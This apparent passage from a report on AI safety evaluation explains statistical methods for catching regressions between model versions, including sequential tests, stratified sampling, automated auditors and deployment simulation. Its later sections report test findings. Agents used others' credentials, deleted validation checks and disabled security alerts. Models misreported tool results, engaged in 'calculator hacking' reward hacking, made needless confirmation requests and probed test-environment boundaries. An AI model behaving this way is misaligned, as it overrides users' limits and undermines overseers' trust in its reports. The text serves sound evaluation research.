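The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The far end of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes, one of which gives a straight line.

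Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

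Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a specific keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The test prompts and the larger set always came from the same source, and the larger set was at most 1,000 times as large.

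Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues forecast worst cases successfully with their own probability estimates and a related method. But they split their 7,725 reworded requests at random, so variants of the same 309 requests appeared on both sides of the split, which made the test easy. In a harder test, Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Jones's method gave too low a forecast for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

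Schwarzer and Niekum explain that chance alone tends to make the forecast slightly too high. It comes out too low when the probabilities rise faster at the far end than the line does. It also comes out too low when use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because a line fitted to the other prompts can't predict how the model will handle that kind. In one of their constructed tasks, 0.32% of prompts were adversarial. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

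*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that a different method, QLD, instead overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

With typical errors this large, forecasts can't show that an update has doubled a rare risk, though they might reveal a 1,000-fold change. Some of the error should cancel if both versions answer the same prompts, but these studies tested forecasts for single models and did not measure how well they detect a difference between versions.

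### False alarms over a year

Testing at the 5% level produces many false alarms when a developer runs many tests. With 20 categories and 50 updates a year, a developer makes 1,000 comparisons, and about 50 of them will raise an alarm even if no update changes anything. Each update has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the tests would flag about 32 of the 50 updates. If every flagged update led to a $400,000 full re-evaluation, as in the earlier cost example, false alarms alone would cost about $13 million a year.

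The Bonferroni correction for 20 categories reduces the 50 false alarms to about 2.5. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% sensitivity then takes about 4,400 prompts per category, or 88,000 for the whole sweep.

Retesting only the categories that raise an alarm achieves nearly the same result with about a quarter fewer prompts. The developer first tests every category at the uncorrected 5% level, then repeats the test where an alarm went off, using fresh prompts for both versions. A false alarm counts only if it occurs in both tests, which again leaves about 2.5 a year. Because both tests must also detect a real regression, each needs a sensitivity of about 90%, which takes 3,100 prompts. If nothing has changed, one category in 20 needs a retest on average, so the total is about 65,000 prompts per update.

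Fresh prompts are important here because a saved baseline may, by chance, have failed less often than usual when the developer recorded its responses, which makes every later version look worse by comparison. The expected number of false alarms over many years stays the same, but they come in runs, and a run of alarms in one category looks very much like a real regression.

### A test that can stop early

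All these calculations fix the number of prompts in advance. A tester who checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it looks significant will raise too many false alarms, because each check gives random noise another chance to look significant. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows checking at any time without this problem. It treats the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the two versions behave differently.

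1. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a grader gives each response a behavior score between 0 and 1. For toxicity, the score estimates the share of readers who would find the response toxic. Call the baseline's score b and the new version's score b′.
2. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has learned from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which version, but it has not yet seen the current pair.
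3. The betting score for this prompt is S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses. With no tolerance, ε is 0 and the divisor is 1.
4. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each betting score multiplies it.
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the test stops and reports a change. For a false-alarm rate α of 5%, that means a wealth of 20.
6. Otherwise the network trains on the new pair as well, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

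If the versions behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, and no betting strategy makes money in the long run. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the test runs. If the behavior has changed and the network learns to recognize the change, the wealth grows exponentially. If it grows by an average of 0.5% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 600 prompts.

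The tolerance lets the tester ignore changes too small to matter. The test measures the distance between two versions as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), over all permitted networks. Dividing by exp(ε) reduces the gambler's current wealth by a fraction of about ε on each prompt. With a tolerance of 0.01, a bet has to earn more than about 1% per prompt for the wealth to grow.

For rare pass-or-fail behaviors, stopping early saves only a modest share of the prompts. If a failure rate rises from 1% to 2% and the versions fail independently, even a gambler who knew the best bet from the start would need about 1,700 prompts on average, compared with 2,300 for the fixed test. A network that has to learn the bet would need more. Testing many behaviors also requires a correction. For 20 separate tests, the wealth has to reach 400 instead of 20, which takes about twice as many prompts if it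 grows at the same rate.

### How the test performed

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change, setting the tolerance to zero. They used three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral families, and fine-tuned each on unsafe responses to produce ten altered checkpoints. The prompts came from a public collection meant to provoke toxic replies, and Perspective API, an automated toxicity grader, scored the replies.

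The test was run 48 times on each checkpoint with up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, it detected almost 80% of the changes even at the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts the more a checkpoint had changed. Adding random noise to the grader's scores slowed detection but didn't lower the share of changes the test eventually detected.

To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In one set of 24 runs per model, the test raised one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for the other two. A standard statistical test, applied again after every batch, raised two each for Llama 3 and Gemma. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 24 runs is compatible with a rate of about 12%, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence than the experiment. The researchers also compared each of the ten altered Llama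 3 checkpoints with itself and found a false-alarm rate of 8% for one and zero for the other nine.

The tolerance experiments are closer to a developer's situation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five mixtures of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and writing code, and toxicity rose with all five. The mixture that raised it most combined describing code, detecting stereotypes and rewording sentences. It made the model more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

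The tolerance was based on how far Llama 3's outputs shifted when only its sampling settings, such as temperature and maximum length, were changed. With that distance, 0.0038, as the tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models in every one of 24 runs. The detection rate fell as the tolerance was raised toward a model's actual distance from the original, as it should.

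A second pair of experiments shows that a tolerance that sounds reasonable can be large enough to hide a change that users would notice. Both compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model, on translation into and out of English, and set the tolerance to the distance that Llama 3 moved when its prompt included worked examples. For the 8-billion-parameter models, worked examples hardly helped, so the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test detected the better translator in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. For the larger models, worked examples helped a great deal, so the tolerance was 0.0604. The test then detected no difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher.

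The distance is hard to estimate. For two of the altered checkpoints, the estimate was still rising when the researchers had used the entire prompt collection. The test responds to improvements as well as regressions, so someone has to look at the scores after an alarm to tell which kind of change occurred. It also can't be expected to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase activates, because the two versions' scores look alike if no prompt contains the phrase.

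### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed systems, recommends that operators report drift across updates. Such drift is easy to overlook when a test tolerates a difference of up to ε between consecutive versions, because after k updates the latest version can be as far as kε from the first. This limit holds for Richter's measure of distance, since the distance between two versions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

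By the paper's own figures, the version of Llama 3 deliberately made less restrained was at a distance of 0.076 from the original, 20 times the tolerance of 0.0038. In the worst case, 20 updates could each pass the test and together move a model that far. Changes in random directions would partly cancel, so the total would grow more slowly. But successive updates can move a model in the same direction when they share an aim, as OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o did.

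A test with no tolerance can also miss drift, because small steps are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each of 20 updates, from 1% to 3%. A developer who compares each version with the previous one, using 2,300 fresh prompts for each, has a 5 or 6% chance of an alarm at each step, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. Comparing the version after the twentieth update with the original, on the same number of prompts, would raise an alarm more than 99% of the time.

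The baseline should therefore be the last version that went through a full re-evaluation, which is also the version that the safety evidence describes. In one of Richter's two motivating examples, a regulator checks a model in use against the version it had certified.

The drawback of a fixed baseline is that intended changes accumulate along with unintended ones. If a developer deliberately makes a model more willing to discuss medicine, that category will keep raising alarms until the next full re-evaluation provides a new baseline. Also comparing each version with the one before it helps show which update caused a change. If responses are saved, this needs no extra model calls, but it doubles the number of comparisons and, without further correction, roughly doubles the false alarms.

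## Dividing the sweep among categories of behavior

Suppose a developer can afford to give each new version 10,000 prompts. If the developer drew them at random from everything people ask, nearly all would be ordinary requests for help with writing, code or homework. Few would concern the situations in which a bad answer does the most damage. Sampling across categories, which statisticians call stratified sampling, lets the developer choose how many prompts come from each of the categories, or strata. Because the sample no longer resembles real use, the overall result then needs a correction:

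overall failure rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + …

W is a stratum's share of real use, which has to come from records of real conversations, and p is the failure rate measured in that stratum.

Suppose an assistant's use falls into three strata. Everyday help makes up 94% of use and fails 0.1% of the time, medical advice makes up 5% and fails 2% of the time, and conversations about self-harm make up 1% and fail 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.244%. A tester who sampled equally from the three strata and forgot to weight the results by share of use would report about 2.4%, roughly ten times the true rate.

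### Four ways to divide 10,000 prompts

Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of real use, so nₕ = n × Wₕ, where n is the total number of prompts and nₕ the number for stratum h. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, also takes into account how much the results vary within each stratum:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + W₃S₃ + …)

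S is the standard deviation of the results, which for pass-or-fail grading is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.032 for everyday help, 0.140 for medical advice and 0.218 for self-harm. Multiplied by the shares of use, these become 0.0297, 0.0070 and 0.0022, so everyday help receives 76% of the prompts instead of 94%, its share of use. Of all the ways to divide 10,000 prompts, this one gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate.

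A developer who cares more about harm than about the number of failures can multiply each WₕSₕ by the harm of one failure in that stratum. This gives the most precise estimate of expected harm. The table assumes that a medical failure is 10 times as harmful as an everyday one, and a self-harm failure 100 times. Each percentage in parentheses is the chance of detecting a doubled failure rate in that stratum, with a 5% false-alarm rate and separate prompts for the two versions. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated overall rate and the true one.

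| Allocation | Everyday help | Medical advice | Self-harm | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,400 (43%) | 500 (46%) | 100 (27%) | 0.049 |
| Equal | 3,333 (18%) | 3,333 (over 99%) | 3,333 (over 99%) | 0.053 |
| Neyman | 7,640 (36%) | 1,800 (94%) | 560 (89%) | 0.039 |
| Harm-weighted | 940 (8%) | 2,200 (97%) | 6,860 (over 99%) | 0.098 |

Proportional allocation would need about 15,800 prompts to match Neyman allocation's precision. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter on survey sampling, says that the gain from Neyman allocation is usually fairly small and that practitioners often prefer proportional allocation for that reason. The gain is unusually large here because the failure rates differ by a factor of 50.

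Harm weights depend heavily on judgment. If the developer decided that a self-harm failure was only 10 times as bad as an everyday one, the self-harm stratum would get about 1,800 prompts instead of 6,860.

### A precise average or a reliable alarm

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the self-harm stratum takes about 430 prompts per version. Proportional allocation supplies 100, so it would probably miss the change. Neyman allocation supplies enough, but only because self-harm happens to make up 1% of use. If that share were 0.2%, with the difference going to everyday help, the stratum would get about 120 prompts and still need 430.

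Watching the overall rate wouldn't help either. If self-harm failures doubled, the overall rate would rise from 0.244% to 0.294%, and even the Neyman sample would detect that increase only about one time in seven.

The best allocation for an alarm is different because the number of prompts it needs in a stratum depends only on the failure rate and the size of the change, not on the stratum's share of use. The statistics notes *Stratified Sampling* recommend equal allocation for comparing strata, although this makes the overall estimate less precise. But equal allocation gives self-harm 3,333 prompts when 430 would be enough.

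A better plan gives self-harm 430 prompts, medical advice the 1,140 it needs, and everyday help the remaining 8,430. The sweep then has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in each of the two smaller strata, and the standard error is 0.040 points, almost as low as Neyman's. In everyday help, the sweep could reliably detect only a near-tripling. Statistics Canada's *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* describes a more general solution for surveys that need results for both the individual strata and the whole. The designer minimizes a weighted sum of the stratum errors and the overall error.

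With more categories, the minimum sample sizes soon use up the prompt budget. Forty categories of 430 prompts each would take 17,200 prompts, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The developer then has to choose which categories get a reliable alarm, and harm is a better basis for that choice than share of use.

### When some prompts cost more

Prompts also differ in price. An automated grader may be good enough for everyday help, while a clinician may have to read the answers about self-harm. If a prompt in stratum h costs cₕ and the total budget is C, the most precise overall estimate comes from:

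nₕ = C × (WₕSₕ / √cₕ) / (W₁S₁√c₁ + W₂S₂√c₂ + W₃S₃√c₃ + …)

Suppose a prompt costs $0.30 for everyday help, $1.20 for medical advice and $7.50 for self-harm. The original Neyman allocation would cost about $8,650. Under this formula, the same money covers about 15,700 everyday prompts, 1,850 medical ones and 230 on self-harm, and the standard error falls from 0.039 to 0.032 points. But the formula also cuts the self-harm stratum to well below the 430 prompts needed for an alarm. A developer should therefore set the minimums first and apply the formula only to the remaining money.

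### Estimating failure rates before the test

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore treats it as an "oracle", useful for comparison but impossible to apply directly. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes estimating the variation in each stratum from a pilot of a few queries, then dividing the remaining budget accordingly.

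Small pilots are unreliable when failures are rare. With 50 pilot prompts, the everyday stratum has a 95% chance of showing no failures. Its estimated variation would then be zero, so the formula would assign no further prompts to 94% of real use. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than balanced allocation. The allocation procedure in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) guards against this with a lower limit on the estimated variation and a minimum number of samples per stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that keeps revising its estimates as results come in, so an unlucky pilot does less damage.

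A smaller, cheaper model can also stand in for the one under test when estimating how much results vary within each category. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times. They sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed in meaning, and used the level of agreement to estimate the variation in each stratum. On average, their method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers than uniform random sampling for the same precision.

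The questions came from academic and visual benchmarks with known answers, so the saving may not carry over to rare safety failures. Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to each estimate of variation, and the estimates themselves can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum can get more than about 1.7 times as many prompts for its size as another. This keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional.

The baseline version's failure rates from the last sweep are a good stand-in for the updated model's, and the developer already has them. But an update can cause a regression in a category where the old model never failed, which is another reason to keep a minimum sample in every stratum.

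### Where the categories come from

Many lists of categories, including the one Qi and colleagues used, start from a usage policy, the developer's rules on what people may do with its model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* names child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity among the areas the company's policy covers.

Usage policies mostly cover misuse by users, while a behavior specification describes how the model itself should act and so adds categories such as honesty. The tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 cover user wellbeing, honesty and conduct as an agent, as well as safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes categories for getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive actions and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents.

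Incident records fill some of the remaining gaps, because they include failures that a list based on forbidden requests would miss. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The user hadn't asked for anything harmful, and the agent was trying to obey. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites another example from Anthropic's own account of problems in August 2025, when corrupted output put stray non-English characters into Claude's answers.

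Some prompts belong in two categories. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a well-meant request with a high risk of accidental harm. If the user has hinted at suicide, the same question belongs under self-harm. The formulas assume that every prompt belongs to exactly one stratum, so the tester needs a rule for such cases and has to apply it to both versions of the model.

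Sensitive categories also need harmless prompts. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic regards refusing to engage with someone in crisis as a failure in itself. The company recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, which turns each sensitive category into two and roughly doubles the number of prompts.

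Using more categories makes a regression easier to locate but harder to detect. With 10,000 prompts and 40 equal categories, each gets 250, enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 12%. With 100 categories, the rate would have to reach about 17% to be detected. One category is also worth reserving for prompts that fit nowhere else, because doctests disappeared during an ordinary programming task and emergent misalignment appeared in answers to innocent questions.

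### A small trial with seven Claude models

Chishti and colleagues tried testing by category for companies that build on someone else's model. They propose that such a company write down what the model must do, group its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and hold back an update if any group scores below its threshold. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication code, data validation and structured output such as JSON, and ran each prompt by hand three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6.

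Authentication and database code stayed stable, but the output on JSON tasks changed a good deal. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items. Any of these changes could break a program that depended on the old format, even if the model had improved overall.

The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but it can't show how often such regressions occur. Chishti and colleagues published no pass rates and acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. With about eight prompts per category, a model could pass every prompt and still fail 31% of similar ones. The seven models also differ in size and price, so many of the comparisons are between different products rather than successive versions of one.

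The researchers used Claude's web interface, which doesn't identify the exact version. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that the provider made an unannounced change, but they also saw identical prompts produce passing output on one run and failing output on another, so chance could explain this failure too.

With a fixed threshold, a model can fail a test even if it has not changed. The paper gives the example of a company that requires 100% of JSON outputs to be valid. A model that gets the format right 99.5% of the time would fail that requirement in 39% of tests with 100 prompts. Comparing results with the baseline avoids this problem.

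### Languages, tools and system prompts

Coverage depends on more than the subject of the prompts, because a model may behave differently in another language, with tools, or under another system prompt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which recent Claude models reached or looked beyond the boundaries of their test environment in 21 to 32% of runs, but in about 2% or less when the system prompt described the boundaries and the rules. A sweep with only one system prompt could miss a regression that appears under another.

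A sweep of 10,000 prompts is too small to test every combination of conditions adequately. Forty categories, ten languages, three conversation lengths, and the presence or absence of tools and of a system prompt make 4,800 combinations, which leaves about two prompts for each. A practical alternative is to assign the language, length, tools and system prompt at random within each category. Each language then has 1,000 prompts, enough to detect a rise in its failure rate across all categories from 1% to about 2.7%, and 5,000 prompts include tools.

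The drawback is that a fault confined to one combination is still very hard to detect. If an update damaged only the model's answers about self-harm in Portuguese, the sweep would include only about 25 relevant prompts. A developer who has reason to worry about a particular combination should make it a separate stratum.

### Beyond the first message

Most sweeps send one prompt and grade one answer. In its November 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that people actually extract harmful information by escalating gradually, which these sweeps miss. Ryan quotes the claim that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth."

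In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes the example of a romance scam. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its answers is inappropriate.

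Cisco, which sells security products for AI, attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. Depending on the model, 2 to 65% of the single-prompt attacks succeeded, compared with 8 to 88% of those over several turns. Cisco concluded that a model's single-prompt rate did not reliably predict its rate over several turns.

If one inappropriate answer fails a whole conversation, longer conversations will fail more often. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being inappropriate, 4.9% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn conversations would fail. Testers therefore have to compare versions on conversations of the same length.

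Detecting a general regression takes about as many answers with longer conversations as with single prompts. If the chance of failure per answer doubled from 1% to 2%, a tester would need about 470 five-turn conversations to detect it. That is about 2,360 answers, compared with 2,300 for single prompts, and each takes more compute because the model has to process the earlier turns again. The reason to test with longer conversations is to find failures that occur only after several turns.

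A simulated user also makes versions harder to compare. Once the versions give different first answers, their conversations diverge, so less of the noise cancels than when both answer identical prompts. Scripting the user's turns in some conversations restores the comparison, but a scripted user can't react to what the model says.

Graders can also distort the comparison. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that models used as graders may favor longer responses, or may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. OpenAI's May 2026 revision of GPT-5.5 Instant made answers shorter, and a grader that favored length could have marked that as a regression.

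### Automated auditors

All the methods so far require someone to decide in advance what to ask. An automated auditor is a model that makes up scenarios and adapts them to the tested model's behavior. Anthropic has released two open-source tools of this kind. Petri (October 2025) gives the auditor a short plain-language instruction, such as to find out whether a model will deceive its user. The auditor then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, and another model scores the transcript. Bloom (December 2025) starts with a description of one behavior and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Petri is better suited to looking for unknown problems, and Bloom to measuring a problem the developer can already describe.

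OpenAI uses auditor agents that can also alter the task and its environment between attempts. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A list of single prompts would be unlikely to uncover any of these behaviors, because each arose when a model met an obstacle partway through its work.

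Audits take more computation than single prompts. At 30 cents each, 10,000 graded responses cost $3,000. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $1.84 per run for agent tests, and at that price $3,000 would buy about 1,600 audits, or about 40 for each of 40 categories. The real numbers would be lower, because every audit also needs an auditor and usually a separate grader.

The findings are also hard to turn into a failure rate. An auditor looks for failures instead of sampling from real use, so the share of audits that find one depends on how hard it searches. Neither the stratum weights nor the rule of three applies to such a search. To compare two versions fairly, the developer has to keep the auditor, its instructions and its budget the same. Even then, the auditor may find a weakness in only one version when both have it.

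Auditors can miss things that a person would notice because they look for what their instructions describe. An auditor searching for deception, for example, has no reason to count doctests. The tested model may also recognize that a scenario is invented. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An artificial scenario can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

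Audits are most useful for finding new categories to add to a sweep. When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's existing tests, the company checks the finding and turns it into a fixed test that it can use to compare models.

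## Replaying real conversations through the new version

An automated audit can find unexpected failures, but it doesn't show how often they would happen in use. To help find failures and estimate their frequency, a developer can take conversations that people had with the previous version and have the new version write the next reply. The prompts then reflect the actual mix of requests in ordinary use, including ones nobody would have thought to put in a category. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well the method had forecast the behavior of three models in the GPT-5 series.

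### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the one users will have.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
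4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a grader for each kind, and count. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, to see whether the forecast got the direction and the rate right and whether the list missed anything.

Each replay produces only one new reply, but the conversation before that reply can be long. A replay can therefore catch a failure that depends on many earlier turns, but not one that develops as the user reacts to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

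They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 behaviors: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misconduct by the model itself, such as misreporting what a tool had returned. At the 30 cents per graded response assumed earlier, replaying 200,000 conversations would cost $60,000, or more if each behavior needs its own grading call. The $60,000 is 12 times the price of the sweep in the earlier example, but much less than the $400,000 full re-evaluation.

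The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence because the researchers committed to them before seeing the outcomes. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

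### Which way a behavior will change

OpenAI's usual tests of disallowed content consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether the simulation or these hard prompts better predicted the direction of change in real use. The hard prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). For changes of that size across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

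Results on hard prompts can mislead, as the failures involving help with violent crime show. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, these failures rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3. Hard prompts come from situations in which earlier models failed, and a new model can do worse in those while doing better in ordinary situations, which are far more common.

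The simulation's advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five, but a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where every model had passed every hard prompt, so the prompts could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, which is close to guessing for both.

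### How often it will happen

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. But a developer can make a forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than that assumption. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

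| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the number of failures K in N real replies:

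score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. Common behaviors carry the most weight in the score, so three of them largely decided the result. The simulation's big gain on misreported tool results roughly canceled its big loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking made its average worse than that of the no-change assumption.

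This is compatible with the good results on direction. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so assuming no change was nearly right, while the simulation added errors of its own. The simulation came closer to the real rate than assuming no change did on eight of the 11 behaviors that changed by at least 1.5×, and on three of the nine that changed less.

A developer doesn't know in advance which behaviors have changed. The direction forecasts compare one version's simulated rate with the other's, so an error that affects both versions equally cancels out. That comparison is more useful for finding regressions than the forecast rate itself.

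The simulation also forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories. The researchers don't count this as a confirmed result, because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It was the only significant new kind of misconduct that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. When they later audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking there too.

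This behavior is the best argument for replaying real conversations, since a list of test prompts written before GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have included it. But it is only one behavior, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but it was designed to catch only behaviors that occur more than about three times in 100,000 replies.

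The forecast for calculator hacking was also the worst. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate had tripled, so a developer relying on the forecast would have been wrong to think the problem was nearly solved.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If the simulated environment perfectly matched the real one, the rates of each behavior would differ from those in real use only by chance. Mismatches between the two environments caused most of the large errors, including this one. Without them, the largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

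A developer can run the same check before a release by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misconduct.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through both models and compared the results. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall 40%. False claims to have finished work fell by about 30%. There was no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misconduct. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so testing 20 unchanged behaviors would produce about two false alarms.

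The fifth step has been harder to keep up. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet, and outsiders can't repeat the main study without OpenAI's private data.

### Replaying an agent's work

A model can often write a chat reply from the conversation alone, but an agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of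 network services.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. In OpenAI's next two system cards, the figure was about 42%.

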